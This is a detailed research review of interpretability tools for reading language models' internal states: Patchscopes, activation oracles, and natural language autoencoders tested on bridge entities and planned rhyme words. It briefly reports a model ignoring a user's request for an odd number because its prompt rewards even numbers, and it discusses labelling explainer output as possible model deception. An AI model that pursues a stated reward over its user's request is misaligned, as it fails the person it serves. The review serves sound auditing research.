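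For each Gemma 2 model, they took activations from seven layers and inserted each one at two different layers, which gives 14 readings per question. They call the explanation faithful if any reading contains the bridge entity named in the explanation. They also recorded whether any reading contained the true bridge entity, which may differ from the named one. The table shows results for 1,500 questions that each model answered correctly and 1,500 that it answered wrongly.

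| Model | Accuracy on full dataset | True entity read, right answers | True entity read, wrong answers | Stated entity read, right answers | Stated entity read, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.3% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 58.5% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 64.9% | 46.9% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 52.9% | 29.6% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

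Bhan and colleagues find it remarkable that when models answer correctly, their activations contain the correct bridge entity only 48% to 65% of the time. They suggest that the models reach many answers through shortcuts or other routes. This is plausible because shortcuts are common in two-hop datasets, but it assumes that Patchscopes would have found the bridge entity if it were there.

They also tested Gemma 2 27B on SOCRATES, the dataset screened to exclude questions with shortcuts. If missing readings mostly indicated shortcuts, Patchscopes should find the bridge entity more often when the model answers these questions correctly. Instead, it found the entity less often, in 36.4% of cases. This rate rests on comparatively few cases, because the model answered only 3.4% of the questions correctly. Nearly all bridge entities in SOCRATES are also years, which Patchscopes may identify less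 reliably than directors. Still, many of the missing readings probably occurred because Patchscopes failed to detect the bridge entity.

The successful readings are also open to doubt. In Gemma 2 2B, Patchscopes finds the true bridge entity equally often whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Bhan and colleagues take the readings on wrong answers as a sign that Gemma models often complete the first hop and fail at the second. But the readings would look the same if the explanation run itself identified Bergman from a representation of *Persona*, whether or not the target model had done so. The gap between right and wrong answers in the larger models doesn't settle this, because when the target model answers correctly, both it and the explainer are more likely to know who directed the film.

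The rise with model size is also ambiguous, because each model explains its own activations. Gemma 2 27B may compute more bridge entities than Gemma 2 2B, or it may just describe them better. Something similar happened with SelfIE on the text-based games. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2-Chat did not follow the instruction to choose between two options in 27% and 18% of cases, compared with 4% for the 70B version, but all three were about equally accurate when they did follow it.

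These uncertainties matter because Bhan and colleagues attach strong labels to combinations of what the model states and what Patchscopes finds. When a model answers correctly and states the true bridge entity, but Patchscopes doesn't find it, they call the model an "explainer parrot". This label covers 15% to 20% of correct answers, depending on the model, but it is wrong if the entity was in the activations and Patchscopes missed it. When the model states a wrong bridge entity and Patchscopes finds the true one, the label is "deceptiveness or hallucination", which covers 3% to 6%. If Patchscopes inferred the entity instead of reading it from the activations, an honest mistake is labelled as possible deception. Bhan and colleagues note that the categories rely on the interpreter's ability to decode the activations.

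### Patchscopes as its own witness

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan and colleagues chose to look for the bridge entity where Biran and colleagues had located it with Patchscopes in *Hopping Too Late*. They found it there too, which shows that Patchscopes gives similar results on Gemma, Mistral, LLaMA and Pythia models, but not that the results are correct. If the explanation run tends to resolve "the director of *Persona*" by itself, it will do so at the same position in both studies.

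Some of the causal evidence from the previous section avoids this circularity because it doesn't require text from an explainer. This includes Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California and Yang, Sun and colleagues' suppression of words related to the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues' attention-blocking experiment doesn't need Patchscopes either, but it is less specific to the bridge entity.

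These results make it likely that Patchscopes sometimes reads a real state. They can't validate its answer on a particular question in Gemma 2, because nobody swapped the bridge entity for that question in that model. Bhan and colleagues used a suitable kind of intervention in a separate experiment on classifying news articles and legal clauses, where they subtracted a concept's vector from the activations and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. For two-hop questions, they only checked whether Patchscopes could detect the bridge entity, and argued that detecting it strongly indicates that the entity is important.

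A more recent method makes the intervention part of the readout. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, introduced Concept Lens to find bridge entities whose names are several tokens long. One prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon" and the bridge entity is "black hole". The method works in three steps:

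1. A token-level lens, such as the Jacobian lens, ranks single tokens for an activation. In this case "black" comes eighth.
2. The target model receives the prompt and each promising first token, and completes it into candidate concepts such as "black hole".
3. For each candidate, the method derives a vector by asking the model to keep the concept in mind while it reads an unrelated sentence about Paris. It then ranks the candidates and ordinary tokens by how closely their directions match the original activation.

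A test on 2,400 multi-hop prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters measured how often the correct concept ranked in the top ten at some layer in a middle band. It did so for 36.6% of prompts with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, another token-level lens. With Template Lens, an earlier method that needs a predefined list of concepts, the figure was 21.7%.

In the second step, the model could guess the concept from the text. When it saw the prompt and the correct first token, it completed the whole concept in 89.9% of cases. But the guess only puts "black hole" on the list, and the third step ranks it by comparison with the activation. When Gong, Huang and Wang added the correct concept to the list themselves, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, so most failures come from not proposing it. A high rank could still reflect a loose association with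 gravity and light. However, there is also causal evidence from the same vectors that produce the readout, and it doesn't depend on Patchscopes. Replacing one concept's vector with another's shifted the models' answers towards those that fit the replacement.

### Familiar associations and purple broccoli

*Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that Patchscopes substitutes its own knowledge when asked about attributes such as color. The researchers gave models a short prompt that contradicts a common association, for example by describing broccoli as purple. They took the activation at "broccoli", which comes after "purple" and can therefore carry the color, and inserted it into a question asking whether the color of x is green or purple. An explainer that reads the activation should choose purple. The researchers also repeated each question with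 the two colors in the opposite order, in case the model favored whichever came first.

They selected items for which the model clearly preferred one color without context. For these items, four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave the color from the prompt in only 23% to 48% of cases, even though there were just two options. When the models completed a sentence without being given options, the rate was 5% to 18%. Results for other attributes varied more. Llama 3 8B never gave the answer from the prompt on two-option questions about gender, but did so on 67% of questions about age.

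Some of these failures may occur because the activation didn't carry the color strongly enough. To isolate the effect of familiar associations, Gong, Yang and colleagues compared these items with others for which the model had no clear preference. Explanations were correct 18.84% less often on average for the items with a strong preference, with drops ranging from 11.84% to 28.47% across models. For Llama 3.2 1B, they also found that the preference tended to be stronger when a noun appeared much more often with one color than the other in training text, but frequency alone predicted the preference only modestly better than chance.

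They didn't test bridge entities, but high accuracy on two-hop questions could come from the same tendency to report familiar associations that produces green broccoli. With purple broccoli, the error is visible because the familiar color contradicts the prompt. For Dallas, the familiar association is Texas, which is also the correct bridge entity, so an explainer that ignored the computed state and fell back on what it knows about Dallas would still be marked correct. Many bridge entities are like this, since people tend to write two-hop questions about the best-known facts about a song, film or city.

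The habit would also distort the swap test. If researchers replaced Texas with California inside the target model and Patchscopes still output "Texas", the explainer might have overridden an activation that did contain California. This failure would be evidence against Patchscopes as a tool, but it wouldn't show that the state was unreadable.

Gong, Yang and colleagues propose a correction called BALOR. They run the explanation prompt once with the inserted activation (*T*) and once with the ordinary word "broccoli" in its place (*T\**), and subtract part of the second set of scores from the first:

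$$p(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,l(y \mid T) - \alpha\, l(y \mid T^*)\big]$$

Here *l* is the model's score for a token *y* before conversion to a probability, and α sets the strength of the correction. On the two-option color questions, the more stable version of the method raised the rate of correct explanations to between 49% and 73%.

BALOR suits cases where context changes an attribute, but it could make results worse for bridge entities. The second run would contain the word "Dallas", which the model readily associates with Texas, so the correction would lower the score for Texas even if the target model had computed it. The second run is more useful without the correction, as a text-only baseline. If the word "Persona" alone makes the explainer write "Ingmar Bergman", finding his name after inserting the activation is weak evidence that the target model computed it.

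Researchers could reduce the problem by asking different questions about the same entity. *Persona* is set on the island of Fårö, so one question could go through the film's director and another through its setting. An explainer that relies on the strongest association would tend to output "Ingmar Bergman" for both. If it output "Fårö" for the question about the setting, that would at least show the relation in the question affected the activation, although the lookup might still have happened during the explanation run.

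### Training an explainer to answer questions

Training could in principle teach an explainer to rely on the activation, and LatentQA is an attempt to do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure. A separate language model writes a control prompt, intended to give the target model's activations some attribute such as a goal or a persona, along with questions and answers about the prompt. The target model processes the control prompt, and the explainer learns to produce each answer from the resulting activations and the question. The training answers are therefore based on the text of the control prompt, and nobody has to know what the target model computed from it.

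Activation oracles extend this method. An oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then one placeholder per activation, then a question. At layer 1, the oracle adds each activation $v_i$ to the placeholder's own activation $h_i$ after rescaling it to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The rescaling lets one oracle handle activations of very different sizes, and the oracle receives only their directions. Karvonen and colleagues added the vectors to the placeholders' activations because replacing those activations, as in LatentQA, made activations grow excessively during training.

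The activation oracles were trained on three kinds of data. The first is the LatentQA set of questions about system prompts, such as what tone an assistant has been told to use. The second is a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive, made from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle receives activations from a run of 1 to 20 tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it. The predicted tokens never overlap with those that supply the activations, so the oracle can't succeed by reading off each token's identity.

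A bridge entity would rarely be the correct answer in any of these tasks. Most of the training is on recovering or continuing text, and the rest is on describing instructions or properties of a text. An oracle that reports Texas for the Dallas prompt is therefore generalizing from its training, whether or not its answer comes from the activations.

The main evaluations by Karvonen and colleagues test whether oracles can report information that is missing from the text, but this information concerns secrets and behaviors that fine-tuning put into a model. The measured results suggest that oracles can generalize well beyond their training data, but they don't include a success rate for intermediate steps in a question. In a summary of the work, Anthropic warns that a target model might notice several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, and that an oracle might draw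 that conclusion itself or, in the worst case, confabulate a plausible guess. The same ambiguity arises with two-hop questions.

An oracle could also infer a bridge entity backwards from the answer. Karvonen and colleagues collect activations halfway through the target model for their evaluations. In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues could read the final answer at the last token slightly before the halfway point, on average. If the activation at "is" already represents Austin, an oracle can answer "Texas" even if the activation represents neither Dallas nor Texas. The swap test has the same problem. After the swap to California, the target model moves towards answering "Sacramento", and an oracle that detects Sacramento can infer California from it. To rule this out, researchers would need to take the activation after the swap but before the answer forms, and confirm with a separate method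 that the answer isn't yet readable there.

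## Rhyming couplets: evidence that the model plans the rhyme word

The best evidence that a language model picks a rhyme before it writes the line comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many open models keep track of the sound the next line has to rhyme with, but researchers have found little sign that these models choose a particular word far in advance.

### Carrot, rabbit, habit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

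The model could have improvised the second line, writing whatever fitted next and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or planned it by picking "rabbit" at the line break and then writing a line that leads there. Models learn to predict one token at a time, so improvisation is the natural guess, and Lindsey and colleagues expected it.

An attribution graph computed backwards from "rabbit" shows that important features were active on the newline, the token that separates the two lines. Features at "it" activate features for rhyming with that sound, which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These word features then promote "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

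As with the Dallas prompt, the researchers tested this hypothesis on the real model. They intervened at one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature taken from another poem. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They also injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

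Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the study doesn't report steering strengths or baseline probabilities. The baseline for the 70% figure is probably close to zero, since few couplets would end in "rabbit" by chance. One of the sample lines for the "rabbit" injection ends in "hare", so the count may be slightly too high. "Green" also doesn't rhyme with "light". The injections show that a word placed at the newline can control the ending, but not how often the model places one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that their tools may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan.

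They then tested whether the plan affects the words before the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. They also resampled the whole line 500 times per experiment, and its structure changed to suit the new final word.

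### Three meanings of "planned"

Someone who says that the model planned "rabbit" could mean three different things:

1. The word can be decoded from an activation at the line break.
2. That activation changes which word ends the line.
3. That activation changes the words on the way, so that "rabbit" fits when it comes.

Being able to decode a future token from a model's activations is, alone, weak evidence that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though continuing the sequence takes no planning.

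An effect on the final word is better evidence of planning, but Hanna and Ameisen don't consider it sufficient. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would probably still write "is", which follows naturally whatever the capital is. They use "forward planning" for a representation that causes a later word, and "backward planning" for one that causes the model to write a context suited to that word. They say that a model plans only if the same representation does both.

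The effect on the words between the line break and the rhyme is the strongest evidence of planning because improvisation doesn't predict it. A model that improvises could store the required sound at the line break and look it up at the last word. Changing the stored sound would change the rhyme but not the rest of the line. Almost any strong disturbance will change the intermediate words, though, so the change is evidence of planning only if the new words make the new ending more likely.

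In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned similar ideas into a test for individual features. The future word must be among the tokens the feature most strongly promotes. Subtracting the feature at an earlier position must also change the next token, change at least one other token before the future word, and remove the future word from the output. They set aside cases where the intervention produces nonsense. The test requires an effect on the intermediate words, but it doesn't check whether the original words led towards the original ending.

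### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They tested whether the rhyme word can be decoded from a model's activations separately from whether the model uses that information. For the decoding test, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from a single activation, and tested the probes on another 200.

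In the largest model of each family, the probes worked much better at the newline than at the first word of the second line, even though the rhyme was about eight tokens away. On ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The newline's advantage over that first word grew with model size, from 11 percentage points in Gemma 3 1B to 38 in Gemma 3 27B.

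The causal test used pairs of first lines that end in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". It copied an activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of patching every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
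| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B makes much use of the rhyme information at its newline. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, patching the rhyme word stops changing the rhyme, and patching the newline starts to change it. Patching the newline at the best single layer changed the rhyme in 63% of samples. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the newline. These figures are imprecise because they all come from five pairs of prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% is 48% to 78%, but even 48% is far above the other models' results.

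An explainer that reads a rhyme from the newline of Llama 3 70B would therefore be reporting information that the model barely uses there. Ma and Rui suggest that this information could accumulate at the newline simply because the model attends to the rhyme word from there, even if nothing later uses it.

The other models may still plan their rhymes despite the low newline figures, because they could attend to the first line's rhyme word throughout the second line. The high figures for patching that word are consistent with this. But patching "fright", like patching "Dallas", may only swap one prompt word for another, so it can't show whether the model has already picked a rhyme.

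### Do the words lead up to the rhyme?

The broadest survey is by Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, who tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sorted first lines into ten rhyme families and subtracted the average activation for one family from the average for another. To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they added this vector at a single token:

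$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{-ain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ick}}\big)$$

When they added it at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Size alone can't explain which models use the newline, because Gemma 2 9B does and the larger Llama 3 70B didn't in Ma and Rui's experiments.

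Maar and colleagues also tested directly whether the earlier words in a line lead up to its rhyme. One model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a first line ending in "brick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete what was left. If the remaining words had been chosen to lead to an "-ick" rhyme, the model should often produce one even without "brick" in its context. Every model returned to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme family led to that family at similar rates, so the steering had changed the earlier words to suit the new rhyme. From this, Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, occurring even in models with 1 billion parameters.

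The test is well designed because it measures whether the words suit the ending, but the planning it detects could begin very late in the line. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Once a model has written "bathed in a golden", "light" is easy to guess. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B carry rhyme information into the second line, and they usually mattered towards the end of that line. In four examples, transferring the two heads' steered activations reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. Calling planning "universal" seems fair if it means preparing the last few words, but would be an overstatement if it means choosing a rhyme at the line break.

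Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely. These results meet their full definition of planning, though only one word ahead.

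Given 985 first lines of couplets, the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. In the larger models, features that signal the approaching end of the second line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound, which is close to improvising. The rhyme features at the end of the first line also affect how the couplet ends. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them and boosted those for another rhyme, the 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

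The steering also changed the intermediate words, but the changed words didn't fit the new rhyme any better. With steering on, a model was about equally likely to end on the new rhyme whether it was completing its original line or the line it had written under steering. It usually finished the steered line with the original rhyme once steering was turned off.

These results don't flatly contradict those of Maar and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and, in their main comparison, also left the steering on. Either the first line or the steering could produce a rhyme regardless of the intermediate words, which would hide a weak effect of those words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive. Hanna and Ameisen also saw hints of short-range planning, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".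 Together, the two studies suggest that open models often prepare a short phrase for the rhyme but seldom build a whole line around it.

### Smaller models without a plan at the newline

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features that met their test for planning. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the final token. Haiku had prepared the same word as its alternative, so a reader can't tell from a line's ending whether the model planned it.

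The same model does seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, the task is to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. Suppressing a feature for "1" at the word "sorted" made the model close the bracket immediately and leave out the instruction that uses the index. Another reported plan, a first-layer feature for the number 2 at the word "find" in the task description, is harder to believe. It appears long before the model writes the formula containing that number. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B switches between planning and improvising even within a single program.

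Jacopin looked for the newline effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. When Gemma 2 2B had a whole line to write, steering at the newline made the injected word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result with "around" was "Around the beach he soon found out," which opens with the injected word but keeps the original rhyme. Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, the number ending in the injected rhyme family fell from 17 without steering to 0 with it. Among all lines, the number rose from 21 to 38, but all 38 contained the injected word, and some only repeated it.

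These experiments depend on finding the right features, so Jacopin also tried activation patching, which doesn't require any features. The test used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word before the newline. Copying the whole newline activation from one poem to the other, at every layer, produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The test covered only Gemma 2 2B, but it was large enough to detect an effect in 1.4% of lines.

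Jacopin (2026) had earlier reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the Haiku result replicated in small models. A later version corrects this. Steering had worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, where it can push the model to output a word directly. Jacopin treats the new results as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not a refutation, since Haiku is presumably far larger than any of these models.

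### Checking a planned word against the output

A planned rhyme word normally appears in the text a few tokens later. If an explainer reads the activation at the newline and returns "rabbit", researchers can compare this with the line the model writes next, and they can repeat the check for thousands of couplets. By contrast, a bridge entity such as Texas may never appear in the text, so researchers need an intervention to show that the model used it.

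Even when an explainer's answer matches the word the model writes, the result needs a text-only baseline, because the explainer could recover "carrot" and "grab it" and guess "rabbit" from them. An answer that doesn't match isn't necessarily wrong. Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, so "habit" would be a real candidate even though the model didn't write it.

An auditor also learns something different from the couplet. The finished text already contains "rabbit", so an explanation adds only that the model already represented the word at the line break. To support that claim, the explainer has to work from an activation at the newline or earlier, because anyone can guess the ending after reading "His hunger was like a starving".

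The swap test also suits this couplet, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to test natural language autoencoders. Researchers could inject "green" at the newline and check whether the explanation changes to match. Suppressing "rabbit" so that "habit" replaces it would be a more natural test, because the model had already produced "habit" as a candidate on its own.

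## Rhyming couplets: what natural language autoencoders report

At the line break of the carrot couplet, the explanation from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) included the word "rabbit" before the target model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written it. Researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and turned the change into a steering vector, which altered the end of the line about half the time. Neither result rules out that the NLA predicted the rhyme from the first line.

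### Training a verbalizer and a reconstructor

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer *V* gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation *h* inserted at a placeholder, and writes an explanation *z* of four or five short paragraphs. The reconstructor *R* sees only the explanation. It keeps the target model's layers up to the one that *h* came from, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of *h*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two models to reduce the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors:

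$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

They scale every activation to length 1 beforehand, so the explanation only has to convey its direction. They report how well an NLA does as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. An NLA that always rebuilt this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

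The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer samples words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Training also penalizes it for drifting far from its earlier way of writing. Without such restraints, the two models could develop a private code that rebuilds activations well but means nothing to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to respond to the words' meaning.

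The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the target model, and an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never encountered an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points, record the activation at the last token of each, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

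The warm start matters for the couplet because these summaries are forecasts. Opus 4.5 gets the text without any activations, and the prompt asks it for the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, and what the model must be "thinking about" where the passage ends. Given the first line of a couplet, Opus 4.5 would very likely mention suitable rhymes. The verbalizer therefore learns to write down a reader's expectations before it is rewarded for reconstructing an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases.

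Chalnev's independent version of the method also uses a supervised warm start followed by reinforcement learning on reconstruction. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, he describes the explanations as often plausible but very lossy.

A high FVE is weak evidence for any single claim in an explanation, because the score covers the whole activation and a planned word may be a small part of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates that the words a model is ready to say account for at most 10% of the variance in its activations. An NLA could therefore reach an FVE of 0.7 by describing a passage's genre, topic and grammar well, even if it got the planned word wrong.

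### "Rabbit" in the explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the words "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the whole couplet from the earlier study. The second line comes after the newline, so it can't have influenced the activation there.

The explanation the researchers print for the newline mentions rabbits about a dozen times and "habit" twice. It describes a playful verse about an animal and gives possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". The researchers conclude that the explanations suggest a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit". Anthropic's less cautious announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that the explanations show such a plan.

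Much of the explanation is false. It mentions a header reading "Foolish poetry!", a request for help with a poem, and a line about painting in a white jacket, none of which is in the prompt. Anthropic itself uses the white jacket as an example of NLA hallucination. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and for information that recurs, and here the recurring theme is clearly the rabbit. But repetition within one explanation isn't much reassurance, because each word the verbalizer generates depends on the ones before it, so a single mistaken "rabbit" could easily lead to ten more. The frequency of "rabbit" across repeated explanations of the same activation would be more informative, but the researchers don't report it.

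The explanation also contains no claim that the model has planned a word. It describes "rabbit" as the final token before the newline, although the line ends in "grab it,". This is a false claim about the input, and the researchers supply the claim about computation themselves. The mistake may count slightly in the NLA's favor. Someone who recovered the first line and thought about rhymes would say that "rabbit" comes next, whereas a verbalizer that found a strong trace of "rabbit" in the activation might not distinguish a planned word from one already in the text. But the explanation contains so many other invented details that this error is only weak evidence.

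The explanation offers clearer evidence for the opposite reading. It quotes an invented line, "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it", which is almost the same as the real one. The verbalizer had evidently recovered the carrot and the grabbing, and anyone would guess a rabbit from those clues.

### From rabbit to mouse

To test whether the explanation had any causal connection to the model's output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's activation at the newline, at the layer on which they had trained the NLA:

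$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edit}}) - R(z_{\text{orig}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

The subtraction should remove most of what the two versions share, so the white jacket probably does little harm here. The strength α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, because some partly broke down. In one, the hunger was like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another included a note in brackets about intended humor. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. A strength of 0.5 is a large change, since the added vector is half as long as the activation.

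Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the steering made the model abandon its rhyme. Changing "rabbit" to "habit" would have tested whether steering can make the model choose a different rhyme, because "habit" also rhymes with "grab it".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried direct patching, which replaces the newline activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, rescaled to the original length:

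$$h \rightarrow \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{R(z_{\text{edit}})}{\lVert R(z_{\text{edit}})\rVert}$$

This test is more demanding because there is no strength to tune, and the only information kept from the original activation at that layer is what the edited explanation also conveys. On Opus 4.6, the intervention didn't change the model's behavior.

The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. An inaccurate reconstruction could explain why "mouse" failed to appear, but it explains less well why the ending stayed the same, since the patch had overwritten the activation that supposedly contained "rabbit". Opus 4.6 must have been able to get its ending from somewhere else. Later tokens could have picked it up from the newline at an earlier layer, or they could have used the first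 line directly, as seems to happen in many of the open models in the previous section.

Direct patching did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it consistently produced "mouse" using an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning mechanism. This suggests that the choice of layer matters, but the two experiments differ in both model and layer, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference. Trying several layers in Opus 4.6 would help, but each would need its own NLA, and training one takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, which is presumably far smaller than Opus 4.6, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

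### Steering with a guess

The experiment would probably have had the same result even if the verbalizer had found no trace of a plan and had guessed "rabbit" from the carrot and the rhyme. The researchers could have changed the word to "mouse", used the reconstructor to produce a vector pointing from rabbits to mice, and added that vector regardless of how "rabbit" got into the explanation.

The experiment therefore mainly tests the reconstructor. It shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction that Opus 4.6 responds to, which is a separate question from whether the verbalizer correctly described the original activation. A simple control would help to distinguish the two. A language model that sees only the first line could write an explanation in the same style, and researchers could make the same edits and steer with the result. If "mouse" appeared just as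 often, the steering would provide no evidence that the verbalizer had extracted any information from the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves raise a different objection, that the steering may simply promote text with "mouse" in it because the edited explanation contains that word. They contrast this with another experiment on Opus 4.6, where the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers and the user asks for a random odd number. The model usually gives an even one. The researchers took an explanation from the end of the formula, changed it to say that even numbers are penalized, and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random steering vector, and every answer was still a number. That edit doesn't name the output it produces, so it can't work just by promoting a word.

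The reward experiment makes the method more credible, but that support only partly extends to rhymes. The prompt states the reward formula, so the explanation didn't have to reveal anything the text leaves unstated. The behavior is also fragile. The researchers could not replicate it through Anthropic's public interface, and small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers.

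Still, the mouse experiment shows that later parts of Opus 4.6's computation apparently treat some of the content at the newline as the word to end on, which a planning mechanism would need. Opus 4.6 wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious" before "mouse", whereas when Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B at the newline, the injected word was nearly always the first word of the line. A general tendency to mention mice wouldn't predict that "mouse" would come at the end. The experiment doesn't show that the model had put "rabbit" at the newline by itself, or that the words in between changed to suit the mouse, since "ferocious" fits a mouse no better than "starving" does.

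### The couplet as a test of the explainer

Of the four conditions for a good test, the couplet clearly meets one: "rabbit" isn't in the text before the newline.

The causal evidence should come from outside the explainer, but the steering vectors for Opus 4.6 come from the NLA's own reconstructor. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. Opus 4.6, a newer model from the same company, may well plan in the same way, but even large open models differ in whether they rely on the newline. The failed patch on Opus 4.6 is a further reason for caution. Haiku is the better case, because there the NLA and an independent method agree on the model, the position and the layer.

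The explainer should also be unable to infer the state from the text. The couplet meets this requirement poorly, because the verbalizer had recovered the clues it needed to guess the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't compare the verbalizer's explanation with a text-only baseline. A better couplet would have a first line with many equally good rhymes, so that a reader could seldom guess which one the model will write.

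The remaining condition is that the explanation should change when the model's internal state changes but the text doesn't. The mouse experiment instead edited the explanation and changed the output. Researchers could test the verbalizer itself by injecting "habit" or "green" at the newline, as long as they did so below the layer that the NLA reads. This would be easiest on Haiku, where features for those words already exist.

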